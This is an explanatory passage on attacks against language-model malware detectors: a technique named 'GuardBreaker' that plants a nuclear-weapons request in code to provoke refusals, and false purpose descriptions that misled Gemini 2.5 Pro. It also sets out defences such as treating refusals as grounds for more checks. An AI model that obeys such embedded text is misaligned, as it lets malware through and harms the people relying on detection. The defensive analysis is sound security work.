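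A fixed rule outside the model should determine what happens when the model refuses to analyze a file. BugsToday recommends sending the file for further analysis and never counting a refusal as a clean result. According to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」*, ESET similarly advises that no single model should decide whether code is safe and that a missing answer should trigger more checks. In Saul and colleagues' test of 1,000 reports, this rule would have sent three files for further analysis, all of them malicious.

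Attackers could try to exploit that rule by provoking refusals in large numbers. ESET warns that they might push files towards human review to cause delays. But a sandbox or an ordinary classifier can examine the files before a person does, and neither will refuse because of a comment about nuclear weapons. ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, told Help Net Security that some of these other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

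The effect of a false description in a file also depends on how the language model is used. Gemini wrote Trident's rules from files that people had already labelled as malware, and the researchers tested the rules on harmless programs. An ordinary program applies these rules, and a false description in a new file can't change them. The description can affect the result only if the rules and the decision trees disagree and Gemini casts a vote. If a language model alone classifies the file by reading it, an attacker needs to fool it only once to get malware through.

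Of the detectors covered so far, language models come closest to assessing an attacker's intent, because they can judge a program by its apparent purpose. This helped Trident recognise new malware families by their behaviour. But it also gives attackers a reason to lie about a program's purpose, which would not affect a detector that only counts imported functions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of security software led it to accept a false explanation. Developers have to anticipate such lies and decide which of a file's claims to check.
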